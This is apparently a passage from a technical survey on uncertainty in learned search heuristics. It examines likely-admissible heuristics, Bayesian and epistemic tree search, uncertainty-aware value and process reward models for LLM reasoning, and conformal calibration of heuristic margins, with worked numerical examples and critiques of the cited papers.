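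The true rate of overestimation is also unknown. Marom and Rosman acknowledge that y_α is not formally likely-admissible, because the network trains on plans that are not optimal. Their tables report plan quality but not how often y_α exceeded a state's true cost. At α = 0.1, where y_α should overestimate the cost of nine states in ten, 30.7% of the 15-puzzle plans were still optimal.

For its final heuristic, IDA* used a second, non-Bayesian network with one output for the mean and one for the aleatoric variance. The weight-uncertainty network needs many passes per state, which was too slow for planning, so it only generated tasks. If network passes took up most of the 26.7 seconds per puzzle at α = 0.9, 100 passes per state would have taken about 45 minutes per puzzle. During training, the program set the variance to 1 for states that seemed farther from the goal than 95% of the training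 examples. At test time, it used the aleatoric variance alone, on the assumption that epistemic uncertainty had become negligible.

In the example of the five networks, the aleatoric variance is 4 and the epistemic variance is 2.5. Leaving out the epistemic variance raises the estimate at α = 0.9 from 16.7 to 17.4, and the probability that the true cost is at least as high as the estimate falls from 90% to 84%. For an unfamiliar state with an epistemic variance of 12, the probability would be 74%. The error is therefore largest where the network has the least relevant data.

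On the 15-puzzle, even the aleatoric variance was partly artificial. The input describes the whole board, so in principle a network could learn the minimum number of moves from every state to the goal. Marom and Rosman added noise by randomly switching off 2.5% of the hidden units during training, and a different rate would probably have produced a different heuristic at the same α. An engineer can still tune α on held-out puzzles until the plans are good enough.

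### Comparison with exact heuristics

Such a heuristic is useful only if no admissible heuristic is as fast. For the pancake puzzle, the admissible gap heuristic is far faster. It counts the places where neighboring pancakes are not consecutive in size. A flip can fix at most one of these, so the count never overestimates the number of flips needed. With the gap heuristic, the search solved every task optimally in 0.03 seconds, compared with 199 seconds for the learned heuristic at α = 0.9.

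The 15-puzzle results are not much better. At α = 0.95, the search took 74.6 seconds, barely less than the 80.7 seconds with the Manhattan distance, and a third of its plans were not optimal. The Manhattan distance is also a weak baseline. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Search with Neural Networks*, solved the same 100 test puzzles optimally in 0.03 seconds each with pattern databases of about 577 megabytes. They used different hardware and A* instead of IDA*, but these differences can hardly explain a gap of three orders of magnitude.

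The case for the learned heuristic is strongest on the 24-puzzle, where exact search generated 65 billion nodes per task and search with the learned heuristic, at α = 0.9, generated about a hundredth as many. However, an engineer who can accept plans 2.6% longer than optimal has other options, such as weighted A*, which multiplies an admissible heuristic by a factor w and returns a path at most w times as long as the shortest. Marom and Rosman did not include weighted A* in their comparison.

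### Training that penalizes overestimates

An engineer can train the network to favor low estimates instead of subtracting a margin afterwards. Sahay used a squared loss that counts overestimates 100 times as heavily as underestimates. For the earlier pair of identical-looking states with costs of 18 and 22, this lowers the best estimate from 20 to (100 × 18 + 22)/101, or about 18.04. This is still slightly too high for the state with a cost of 18, and any finite weight would leave some overestimate.

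Sahay therefore also subtracted a fixed offset from every estimate, equal to the largest overestimate found on 10,000 validation states. On the 8-puzzle, where Sahay checked estimates against exact distances, this raised the share of states without an overestimate from 98.0% to 100%. To set the offset, however, Sahay measured overestimates against the number of scrambling moves, which can exceed the true distance. This makes the offset too small, although the paper gives it as a reason to call the offset conservative. If ten moves scramble a cube that is only seven moves from solved, an estimate of nine is two moves too high but is not counted as an overestimate.

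A known admissible heuristic can also inform training. *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (Núñez-Molina, Asai and colleagues, 2023) models the cost as a Gaussian truncated below the admissible value, and uses the mean of the truncated distribution as the estimate. If the network predicts a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 2, and the admissible value is 19, the estimate becomes 20.3. Training this way made the estimates more accurate in most of the paper's comparisons. In greedy best-first search on a version of blocksworld, the share of problems solved within 10,000 evaluations rose from 84% with an ordinary Gaussian to 88% with the truncated one. But truncation can only raise estimates, so it doesn't prevent overestimates or help a search that must return an optimal path. A low quantile of the same distribution might help. In the example above, it would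 be about 19.2 at α = 0.9, which is cautious without falling below the known bound. The paper leaves likely-admissible heuristics to future work.

Futuhi and Sturtevant built a preference for low estimates into a classifier that assigns a probability p_k to each possible distance k. For a state with true value h*, their loss is

−log Σ_{k ≤ h*} (k/h*)^β p_k − η log p_{h*},

where β controls the penalty for underestimating and η is small. Suppose the true value is 8 and β is 1. Splitting the probability equally between 7 and 8 gives a first term of 0.06, while splitting it between 8 and 9 gives 0.69. The usual cross-entropy loss would be 0.69 in both cases.

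They trained networks to reproduce pattern databases for the 3×3×3 Rubik's Cube, each of which covers only some of the cube's pieces. The table compares these networks with networks trained with a cross-entropy loss and with a compressed database of about the same size, which stores the minimum of each group of entries and so never overestimates. Higher average values guide the search better if the heuristic is admissible.

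| Pieces covered | Average value, full database | New loss | Cross-entropy | Compressed database | Overestimates, new loss | Overestimates, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 8.76 | 8.76 | 8.76 | 6.84 | 0.00003% | 0.2% |
| 7 edges | 8.51 | 7.45 | 8.44 | 6.83 | 0.002% | 1.4% |
| 6 edges | 7.65 | 6.92 | 7.46 | 6.68 | 0.009% | 9% |

These rates are low enough for the power bound to be informative. Any cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, so the bound is 0.99998^20, or 99.96%, although the states on a solution path are not a random sample of the database. The database entries are lower bounds, so an estimate above an entry can still be below the real distance, and the true risk may be lower. But the heuristics are not strictly admissible. Futuhi and Sturtevant describe the corner network as fully admissible, but the rate in their table corresponds to overestimates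 in about 26 of its 88 million states.

### Guarantees from checking and from sampling

Li and colleagues had already removed the last overestimates by checking every entry. Their classifier also returns a low quantile, the smallest distance at which the cumulative probability reaches a threshold q. They lower q until the classifier overestimates no entry in the database, so the worst entry determines the threshold for all the others. In one of their examples, the network gives a probability of 1.63 × 10⁻¹⁸ to a state's correct value of 1 and almost all the rest to 2. Lowering q enough to correct this estimate also reduces another state's estimate from 9 to 7.

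Their alternative is to train a second network on the states that the first one overestimates and use the smaller of the two estimates. On the 15-puzzle, this needed an eighth as many expansions as a compressed database of similar size. With a graphics processor evaluating states in batches of 1,000, it took 2.9 seconds, against 3 for the database, and every solution was optimal. But the method requires a complete table of correct values, which Marom and Rosman did not need.

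Without such a table, a guarantee has to extend from a sample of training puzzles to new ones. Sakaue and Oki (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search*, derived such guarantees from the fact that the excess cost of A* is at most the total inconsistency along an optimal path. A move is inconsistent if the estimate falls by more than the move costs, and the difference is the amount of inconsistency. Futuhi and Sturtevant replace this total with the largest overestimate. If the estimates along a path of ten moves alternate between exact and one too high, the total inconsistency is 5 but the largest overestimate is only 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training puzzles, the average excess cost on new puzzles from the same distribution is at most the average of the largest overestimates on the training puzzles plus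 a term of order

H √((n + log(1/δ)) / N),

up to logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of states and H the largest overestimate that can occur.

With the 88 million states of the corner database and overestimates of up to five moves, reducing the extra term to one move would take about 2.2 billion training puzzles, even if the omitted factors were 1, so checking every state would be easier. Futuhi and Sturtevant also prove bounds that depend mainly on the size of the network. For ten layers and a million weights, the same calculation gives about 250 million puzzles. In their experiment with the corner database, the difference between training and new puzzles shrank roughly as 1/√N, so the theory seems to predict the rate of improvement well, even though the sample sizes it requires are impractical.

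## Choosing which branch to explore under uncertainty

Marom and Rosman used a low quantile of the cost, which makes an uncertain state look closer to the goal, so IDA* is less likely to cut it off. Monte Carlo tree search can apply the same optimism by raising uncertain value estimates, since higher values are better. It can also check an uncertain estimate by searching further down the branch before choosing a move, so a good measure of uncertainty could help it choose which estimates to check.

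*A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (Greshler, Ben Eli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a state with two moves. The network values the left move at 15, give or take 10, and the right move at 20, give or take 2. If the values are independent Gaussians and these margins are their standard deviations, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 10.2, and the left move is better with probability 0.31.

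Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search uses only the values, the policy and the visit counts. Suppose the policy gives each move a probability of 0.5 and the search adds the visit term from Reaper-1's formula, with c = 1. If the estimates don't change, the search visits the right move about 100 times before it tries the left one. Swapping the two uncertainties would not change this.

Yet the uncertainties determine what the search could learn. Suppose one look at a move revealed its true value. Looking at the left move and then choosing the better move would gain about 2 points on average over taking the right move without looking. Looking at the right move would gain only 0.004 points, because its value is almost certainly above 15.

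### Tree search with value distributions

Greshler and colleagues assign each move a probability distribution over its value instead of a single number. A simulation starts at the root, draws a random value for each move from its distribution, and takes the move with the highest draw. It repeats this in each state that follows until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree. This is Thompson sampling, which chooses each move with a probability equal to the probability that the move is the best. In the example, it chooses left in 31% of simulations.

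At the new state, the network supplies a Gaussian for the value of each available move. The search then updates the moves that led there using max-backup, which sets a move's value to its immediate reward plus the largest value available afterwards. If the values are independent, the probability that this largest value is at most v is the product of the probabilities that each value is at most v. For a move that leads to the two-move state and earns no immediate reward, max-backup gives a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of 4.4. The mean is higher than both 15 and 20 because the search would take the left move whenever it turned out to be better.

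Max-backup depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose a state has four moves, each with an estimated value of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent, the maximum has a mean of 22.1 and a standard deviation of 1.4. If the network overestimates or underestimates all four by the same amount, the maximum still has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. When errors are shared, max-backup makes the value too high and too certain at every level of the tree. Greshler and colleagues found that max-backup tended to inflate the value of uncertain states. They usually chose the agent's actual move by taking the branch with the highest expected return instead. They leave an efficient method for correlated values as an open problem.

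They also derived a bound on the regret of Thompson sampling. In each simulation, the regret is the difference in value between the best move at the root and the root move that the simulation explored. Over T simulations, the expected total is at most

D · R · √(½ · M · E · T),

where D is the depth of the tree, R the largest possible reward, M the number of moves in the whole tree, and E the entropy of the prior over which leaf is best. The entropy is low if the network has already narrowed the search to a few leaves, so a more informative guide gives a lower bound.

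The bound is too loose to predict results, though. In the paper's own example, a tree with a single rewarded move, it is lower than the regret of a blind search only if the entropy is below 0.5, which is about the entropy of an 80–20 split between two leaves. For a tree with four moves per state, a depth of 10, an entropy of 1 and 250 simulations, the bound is 26 times the largest regret possible. (The correct figure is 53 times, because a step in the proof drops a factor of 2.)

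A variant called Bayes-UCB tree search replaces the random draws with a quantile of each distribution. The quantile level rises with N, the number of visits to the state:

α = 1 − (1 − α₀) · e^(−(N−1)/b).

The best settings in the paper's tests were α₀ = 0.5 and b = 3. On the first visit to the two-move state, the search compares the medians, 15 and 20, and goes right. If the estimates stay the same, α reaches 0.74 on the third visit. The quantiles are then 21.5 for left and 21.3 for right, so the search goes left. If the uncertainties were swapped, it would keep going right. Thompson sampling would choose left 31% of the time in both cases, because swapping the uncertainties doesn't change the spread of the difference between the two sampled values. Thompson sampling therefore spends most of its simulations on the right move even when there is almost nothing to learn there.

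### A maze test with the true errors

To find out whether uncertainty helps, Greshler and colleagues used mazes from ProcGen, a set of games that generates new levels automatically. They trained a value network on 150 mazes and tested it on 500 others. A shortest-path algorithm can calculate the true value of every move in a maze, so they knew the exact error in each of the network's estimates. In one version of the test, they gave the search the size of this error as the standard deviation. All the planners in the main comparison used the same value estimates and the same rule for choosing the agent's actual moves, so they differed only in how they searched.

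On the training mazes, the planners did about equally well. On new mazes, where the network's estimates were worse, every Bayesian search given the network's true errors reached the goal much more often than neural MCTS, the ordinary search with the same network. Among the Bayesian searches, the Bayes-UCB variant did best and Thompson sampling worst. The Bayes-UCB variant kept a clear advantage when the researchers multiplied each true error by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2.

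The advantage disappeared when the standard deviations came from a variance head. Those from an ensemble of five networks did no better. Averaging the five improved the value estimates themselves, which mainly helped neural MCTS.

The learned uncertainties must have caused this failure, because the search succeeded when it used the true errors with the same rule and value estimates. A test with learned uncertainties alone could not have shown whether they or the search rule were at fault.

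However, the true errors contain more information than even a perfectly calibrated uncertainty estimate. In the two-move example, a true error of 10 means the left move is worth exactly 5 or 25, and a true error of 2 means the right move is worth exactly 18 or 22. A calibrated standard deviation gives only the typical error for similar states, so it also assigns a wide range to many estimates that happen to be right. The gain in the maze test is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what good learned uncertainty estimates would achieve. The test with random factors hardly changes this, because an estimate with no error still gets an uncertainty of zero.

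One of the paper's examples shows how uncertainty estimates can help a search by ruling moves out, rather than by drawing attention to doubtful ones. In this maze, the goal was 11 steps away and each planner had 25 simulations. The network estimated the value of moving up at −1.28, with an error of 0.28, and that of the next-best move at −2.20, with an error of 0.20. The gap is 2.7 times the standard deviation of the difference, so the Bayes-UCB search always went up and found the goal. Neural MCTS, whose policy gave that move a probability of only about 38%, spread its simulations over all four directions.

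The test also supports treating simulations and real moves differently. High quantiles worked best during the search, but a low quantile led to clearly more success when the agent chose its real move. A bad move can leave the agent stuck, whereas a wasted simulation uses up one unit of the budget.

Learned variances did help in a second game, Leaper, in which a frog must cross roads and rivers. The test levels could have more lanes than the 100 training levels. The Bayes-UCB search solved far more levels than neural MCTS even without the true errors, and it solved more than 85% with them. Greshler and colleagues attribute this to chance events, such as whether a log will appear in the next frame, which a variance head can learn because they are similar in training and test levels. But none of the planners used one fixed variance for every state, so the experiment doesn't show how much of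 the gain came from the learned variances and how much from the search rule.

### Exploration while the network is still learning

Uncertainty estimates have been more useful for networks that continue to learn. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (EMCTS; Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) adds them to AlphaZero, an algorithm that trains its policy and value network on the results of its own searches. AlphaZero does badly when rewards are very rare, because it has nothing to learn from until it finds one by chance. EMCTS steers the search toward states that AlphaZero has rarely or never visited.

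EMCTS gives each new leaf a variance as well as a value. As it passes these back up the tree, it adds the variance of each reward along the way and discounts the variance of later ones. A move's uncertainty, σ, is the average standard deviation over all simulations that went through it. To select moves, EMCTS replaces the average value q with q + βσ, where β controls how much it explores. Because all simulations use the same network, EMCTS does not assume that their errors are independent. If two estimates each have a standard deviation of 3, their average would have a standard deviation of 2.1 if they were independent, but EMCTS keeps it at 3.

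Oren and colleagues tested EMCTS on Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at every step, either left or right. The agent reaches the main reward only by going right every time, and small penalties along that path discourage it from doing so. On a 40×40 grid, random moves would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. AlphaZero was practically unable to solve the task, while the number of steps that EMCTS needed grew less than exponentially with the size of the grid. Agents that used uncertainty to choose their moves but did not pass it through the search tree learned more slowly than EMCTS. When these agents also had to learn the rules of the environment, only two of five runs solved the 40×40 grid and none solved the 50×50 grid.

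The other test was writing programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. A program was a list of up to ten memory addresses, each with 16 possible values, and the agent received a reward only for a program that passed all the tests. The harder task was to copy the input to the output. Its known solution uses six addresses, and there are about 17 million lists of that length. EMCTS found a correct program in far fewer attempts than AlphaZero. It measured uncertainty by counting how often it had seen each state. This worked much better when programs with the same effect on an example input and output counted as one state than when each complete program counted separately.

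These tasks place lower demands on an uncertainty estimate than the maze test does. The estimate only has to show what the agent has not yet tried, which the agent can count directly. Exploring a state unnecessarily still produces data that improves the network. In the maze test, the network no longer learns and every test maze is new to it, so novelty alone cannot separate good estimates from bad ones. A theorem prover that trains on its own proofs might benefit from uncertainty as AlphaZero did, but after training it is in the same position as the maze planner.

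### Uncertainty-aware value models

Searches over language-model reasoning usually rely on a fixed scorer too. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tried to keep some candidates that the scorer might be underestimating. Their paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, follows up the work of Yu and colleagues on failed beam searches.

Their value model is a language model with a small ensemble in its last layer. It calculates the value of a partial solution as

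v = x·b + x·(W + W₀)·ζ,

where x is the language model's final representation of the text, b gives the mean, W₀ is a fixed random matrix, W is a learned matrix, and ζ is a list of ten random numbers. Training shrinks the second term on the training examples, so that W cancels W₀ there. For unfamiliar text the cancellation is incomplete, and different draws of ζ give different values. The language model needs only one pass per candidate, however many draws follow.

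This spread measures how unfamiliar the text's representation is, rather than how often the model has been wrong about similar text. Training uses each component of ζ with both a plus and a minus sign. If m is the mean, u the second term and y the correct label, the average loss for such a pair is

½[(m + u − y)² + (m − u − y)²] = (m − y)² + u².

The part that trains W does not use the label, so a familiar kind of mistake can receive a wrong value with a narrow spread. The paper acknowledges that predictions with low uncertainty can still be incorrect.

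To select candidates, the search draws one ζ, scores every candidate with it and keeps the best. It repeats this with new draws until it has enough different candidates. All the candidates share each draw, so their errors can be correlated, whereas the max-backup method assumes they are uncorrelated.

The experiments used Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

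| Finished solutions | Independent sampling | Search with ordinary value model | Search with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

With one finished solution, using uncertainty lowers the result by 7.6 points, probably because the random draws sometimes discard the candidate that the value model correctly ranks first. With 16 solutions, it removes nearly all of the ordinary search's deficit against independent sampling. But both searches generate eight candidates for every one they keep, so they produce about eight times as much text as independent sampling for the same number of finished solutions. With equal computation, independent sampling scores higher throughout the table. For example, eight independent samples take about as much computation as one solution from the search, and they include a correct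 solution for 84.7% of problems. A user would still have to pick the right answer out of the eight, and this measure does not include that step.

Part of the gain may come from variety rather than the uncertainty estimates. The measure rewards trying different approaches, and random selection makes the search's choices more varied. When Yu and colleagues kept the candidates with the highest probability of being best, without the randomness, the search solved fewer problems. In their earlier paper, two simple methods that merely relied less on the scorer also helped. Individual selection steps provide better evidence. With the new method, the search dropped every correct candidate 14% less often where correct candidates were rare, and 6% less often elsewhere. On the harder MATH problems, Yu and colleagues describe uncertainty as ineffective because the value model was too poor.

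### Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates the uncertainty of a process reward model (PRM) with Monte Carlo dropout. An initial test used 50 random questions from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Two language models, Llemma-7B and Qwen-2.5-Instruct-7B, wrote the solutions, and two PRMs scored them during a beam search. When a language model's writing differed from the PRM's training data, the scores varied much more between dropout passes and the search was less accurate.

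The test covered only four combinations, and the two language models may differ in how well they solve the problems, which would affect accuracy regardless of the PRM. It also compared whole combinations rather than individual scores, so it doesn't establish that high variance identifies the steps the PRM gets wrong. The paper supports that with selected examples, including one in which an incorrect step scored 0.85 with a variance of 0.032, while a correct alternative scored 0.76 with a variance of 0.001.

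The search method UATS runs the process reward model (PRM) seven times on every candidate step and calculates the mean and variance of the scores. It treats a step as unfamiliar if the variance is above 0.003. (The paper defines this threshold for the standard deviation, but the value fits its examples only as a variance.) UATS runs the PRM more times on an unfamiliar step if the step's mean plus a bonus is close to the best mean among the familiar steps. It then divides the next batch of continuations among the steps in proportion to exp(mean/0.2), so a step with a mean of 0.85 gets about 1.6 times as many as one with 0.76. A second version trains a small controller to adjust the thresholds and budgets during the search.

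Generating a step took 571 milliseconds on average, and one PRM pass took 32, so Song and colleagues counted a step as equal to 18 passes and gave every method the same total compute budget. Using seven passes instead of one increases the compute per candidate by about a third, so UATS can generate about a quarter fewer candidates. The true increase is probably larger with the smallest language model in the experiments, which has 0.5 billion parameters and should generate text faster.

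The table shows average accuracy over 15 combinations of language model and PRM, with budgets from 4 to 256 candidate solutions. DORA, the strongest baseline on average, divides its budget among solutions that take different approaches.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| UATS with fixed settings | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| UATS with learned controller | 72.4% | 17.4% |

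The paper's text gives 73.7% for the controller on MATH-500, but the individual results in its table average 72.4%. Across 15 combinations on that benchmark, UATS with fixed settings leads the best of five baselines for each combination by an average of only 1.3 points, and it trails in one. The AIME set has just 30 problems, so UATS's 2.3-point lead over DORA is equivalent to less than one problem.

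Removing the uncertainty estimates lowered the fixed version's accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.1, 4.3 and 6.8 points in three combinations. These drops may overstate the estimates' importance. The version without them used a single PRM pass instead of the average of several, so some of the loss could come from noisier scores. It was also a weak baseline: in the combination with the largest drop, it reached 57.7%, while DORA reached 62.7% without any uncertainty estimates and full UATS reached 64.5%. An experiment that kept the averages but ignored the variances would separate the effect of the uncertainty estimates from that of averaging.

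Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, use "uncertainty" differently, to mean the variety among the candidate steps at one point in a solution. Where the candidates are nearly alike, their program explores fewer of them, which cuts the amount of generated text by up to 90% at similar accuracy. The variety indicates how much another candidate is likely to add, but not whether the scorer is right, since a PRM could give the same wrong score to twenty nearly identical steps.

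### What the UATS proof depends on

Song and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using uncertainty. Their first proposition is about a search that trusts a single score. They assume that the candidates at each step include an unfamiliar one with probability ε, that the search chooses wrongly in that case with probability at least ρ, and that each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by at least Δ. The expected loss after T steps is then at least TερΔ, which grows linearly with T.

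The second proposition is about a search that averages K_t passes at step t. It chooses the candidate h with the highest value of

R̄_t(h) + √(2 ln t / K_t),

where R̄_t(h) is the average score. If K_t grows in proportion to t, the expected loss grows only as fast as ε√(T ln T).

But the bonus, √(2 ln t / K_t), does not depend on h. Every candidate at a given step gets the same bonus, so it does not affect which one is chosen. The search in this proposition is therefore a greedy search with averaged scores.

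The slower growth comes from a separate assumption that the scores are unbiased, so averaging a candidate's scores over enough passes recovers its true value. The first proposition doesn't make this assumption and lets the search go wrong at a constant rate, so the two results don't compare the search methods under the same conditions. If a wrong step has a true value of 0.3 but its dropout scores average 0.85, more passes only estimate the 0.85 more precisely, and the loss can grow linearly again.

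Even if the scores are unbiased, the bound is not very informative for solutions of ordinary length. For ten steps, with ε = 0.2 and K_t = t, it allows the probability of success to fall by 2.8, although a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

In the actual program, the bonus does affect how steps compare, because only unfamiliar steps receive it. At the fifth step, with the paper's settings, the bonus is 0.20. Its size still does not depend on the individual step's variance, which affects only whether the step counts as unfamiliar. In practice, UATS uses uncertainty to decide which scores to average over more passes, and the experiments support that procedure rather than the proposition.

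### Optimism when the choice is final

Optimism is risky in a search that deletes branches, as the steps with scores of 0.85 and 0.76 show. Adding one standard deviation to each score gives 1.03 for the incorrect step and 0.79 for the correct one, which increases the incorrect step's lead. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.67 and 0.73, so the correct step ranks higher. However, another of the paper's examples is a correct step in unusual wording, with a low score and a high variance, and subtracting would make the search even more likely to delete it.

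The maze planner could use optimistic estimates in its simulations and cautious ones when choosing moves. Beam search explores and commits in the same selection step, so its ranking has to balance the two. This may be why, in the GSM8K experiments, ranking candidates by the mean plus one standard deviation did worse than ignoring uncertainty.

Caution also makes sense because PRM scores tend to be too high. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide the error of a score r into two parts:

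r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Here q₁ is the chance that the language model that generated the PRM's training data would finish the solution correctly, and q₂ is the same chance for the model the PRM now guides. If the guided model is weaker, q₁ is usually higher than q₂, and even a PRM that predicts q₁ perfectly will then overestimate q₂.

They measured both parts on mathematics problems with images. When the PRM scored solutions from the model that generated its training data, its errors centered on zero for familiar problems and were much larger for a geometry set left out of training. For a weaker 2-billion-parameter model, the scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems. This is direct evidence against the assumption that the scores are unbiased. Dropout and ensembles are unlikely to reveal this bias, because it comes from labels that all members share.

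Qiao and colleagues correct the scores with a weighted ensemble. They give more weight to members that seem reliable for the kind of step at hand, then multiply each weight by exp(−r_m/β), where r_m is the member's score, to favor lower scores. They report more accurate scores and better search results on several benchmarks. Suppose three equally reliable members give a step 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, the combined score falls from 0.70 to 0.64. If all three give it 0.8, the combined score stays at 0.8 however small β is, so the method can't remove an overestimate that all the members share. Removing it would take data on how often the weaker model succeeds from such steps.

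## Calibrating a guide with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction measures the guide's errors on problems with known answers (the calibration set) and uses them to set a safety margin. Because the answers are known, it can detect errors that all members of an ensemble share and that the ensemble itself would miss. The method needs only outputs from the guide, so it works for an ordinary network, an ensemble or a process reward model.

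### The procedure

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration set separate from the training data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe steps that amount to the following:

1. Train the guide and fix its weights.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is higher the worse a possible answer y fits the guide's output for the input x.
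3. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration examples.
4. Sort these scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the acceptable error rate.
5. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at most q.

For a learned heuristic h, x is a state, y is its true cost to the goal, and a natural score is the overestimate, h(x) − y. The last step keeps every cost that is at least h(x) − q, which gives a lower bound on the true cost.

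Suppose an engineer draws 99 puzzle states at random, solves them optimally and sets α to 0.1. Then k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest overestimate is 3 moves, the program subtracts 3 from every estimate, so an estimate of 20 becomes 17. For one new random state, the adjusted estimate is at or below the true number of moves with probability at least 0.9. Underestimates count as negative scores, so if the network underestimates almost every solution length, q might be −1, and the program would add one move to every estimate.

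Subtracting a constant from every estimate doesn't change the order of the states, except among those whose estimates reach zero. It still affects A* because the goal's estimate stays at zero. In the small tree where the network estimates h(A) as 6 instead of 3, subtracting 3 lowers f(A) from 7 to 4. A* still expands B first and reaches the goal at cost 5, but A now has a lower f than that path, so A* expands A next and finds the path with cost 4.

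### Why the bound holds

The theorem assumes exchangeability: reordering the calibration examples and the new example would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If C(x) is the set from the last step, then

1 − α ≤ P(y ∈ C(x)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal.

The proof of the lower limit for the 99 states starts by adding the new state's score to the calibration scores, which makes 100. Because the weights were fixed beforehand, the scores are exchangeable like the states, so without ties the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order. It is at most the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of the 100, which has probability 90/100. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), and ties can only raise it. Since k is (n + 1)(1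 − α) rounded up, the probability is at least 1 − α.

The proof makes no assumption about the size of the network's errors, so even a poor network gets a valid bound, but the margin may be too large for the bound to be useful. With eight calibration states and α = 0.1, k is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the method gives no bound.

The calibration states must not come from the network's training set, because its errors are usually smaller there. Their costs must also be correct. If the costs come from a search that doesn't always find the shortest path, the bound applies to the lengths of the paths it found rather than to the true costs. Dropping states that an exact solver cannot finish in time is also a mistake, because the remaining states are easier than the ones the guide will be used on. The training costs, however, can be wrong. If an ensemble were trained on paths that were two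 moves too long, its overestimates on 99 optimally solved states would include the two extra moves, and the margin would include them too.

Sahay's offset, the largest overestimate on 10,000 validation states, is close to a conformal bound. If the validation states and a new state were drawn at random from the same distribution, and overestimates were measured against true solution lengths, the offset would cover the new state's overestimate with probability at least 10,000/10,001. But Sahay measured overestimates against the number of scrambling moves, so we can conclude only that estimates rarely exceed that number once the offset is subtracted. Sahay suggests conformal offsets for future work.

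### Coverage with one calibration set

The probability of 0.9 is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new states. An engineer has only one calibration set, and the resulting bound may hold for more or less than 90% of new states. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this share, if there are no ties, as

Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α, rounded down.

With 99 calibration states, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Coverage is between about 0.85 and 0.94 in 90% of draws of the calibration set, and below 0.9 in 46% of them. With 1,000 states, coverage is typically between 0.88 and 0.92, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 sufficient for most purposes.

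A stricter threshold can protect against an unlucky calibration set. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025), a paper on robot planning, uses the Beta distribution to choose a threshold that achieves the desired coverage with high confidence. For the 99 states, subtracting the 95th smallest overestimate instead of the 90th reduces the chance that coverage falls below 0.9 from 46% to 2.5%.

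### Coverage for each kind of state

Coverage can also be uneven across states. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population split into groups of 90% and 10%. If the sets always contain the true answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one, marginal coverage is still 90%. If the smaller group were the states farthest from the goal, the heuristic would overestimate somewhere on every hard puzzle, because every solution to a hard puzzle starts among those states.

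Conditional coverage would require the bound to hold with 90% probability for each state. A puzzle state has only one true cost, so once the calibration set is fixed, the bound for that state either holds or fails. Coverage of 90% at every state would then mean that the bound never fails, which is admissibility. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) cites proofs that no method can generally guarantee coverage for each input without making the sets trivially large. Some inputs are unlike anything in the calibration set, and without further assumptions the network's error on them could be any size.

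A partial remedy is to sort the calibration states into groups, for example by the network's estimate, and compute a separate q for each group. The theorem then applies within every group, but each group needs its own solved states. At α = 0.1, that means at least nine for a finite bound and many more for stable coverage.

The groups can even depend on the true cost, although it is unknown for a new state. The program tests each possible cost against the threshold for calibration states with that cost, and keeps the costs that pass. This addresses a weakness of the earlier Gaussian example, in which the program had one measurement of each puzzle's cost. Its 90% bound, 1.8 below the posterior mean, held for only 43% of the puzzles with a true cost of 16. Calibrating a single margin on many puzzles from that example would also give 1.8, and the same 43%. Calibrating by true cost would make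 the bound hold for 90% of puzzles at every cost, but for a posterior mean of 20 the bound would fall from 18.2 to 17.4. The measurement alone would give the same bound, so the prior would no longer help.

Bairaktari and colleagues allow groups to overlap, so a state can belong both to the group far from the goal and to the group with the blank tile in a corner. They compute a state's threshold by adding one term for each group it belongs to, and they fit these terms to the calibration scores. The error in each group's coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the average number of calibration examples per group, so halving the error takes about four times as many solved states. They cite an earlier lower bound, which implies that no method can achieve a better rate in general.

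### Margins that vary between states

A single margin subtracts as much from an estimate of 3 as from an estimate of 40. Conformalised quantile regression lets the caution vary by training the network to predict a low quantile of the cost. For the γ quantile, the loss for a prediction t is

γ(y − t) if t is below the true cost y, and (1 − γ)(t − y) otherwise.

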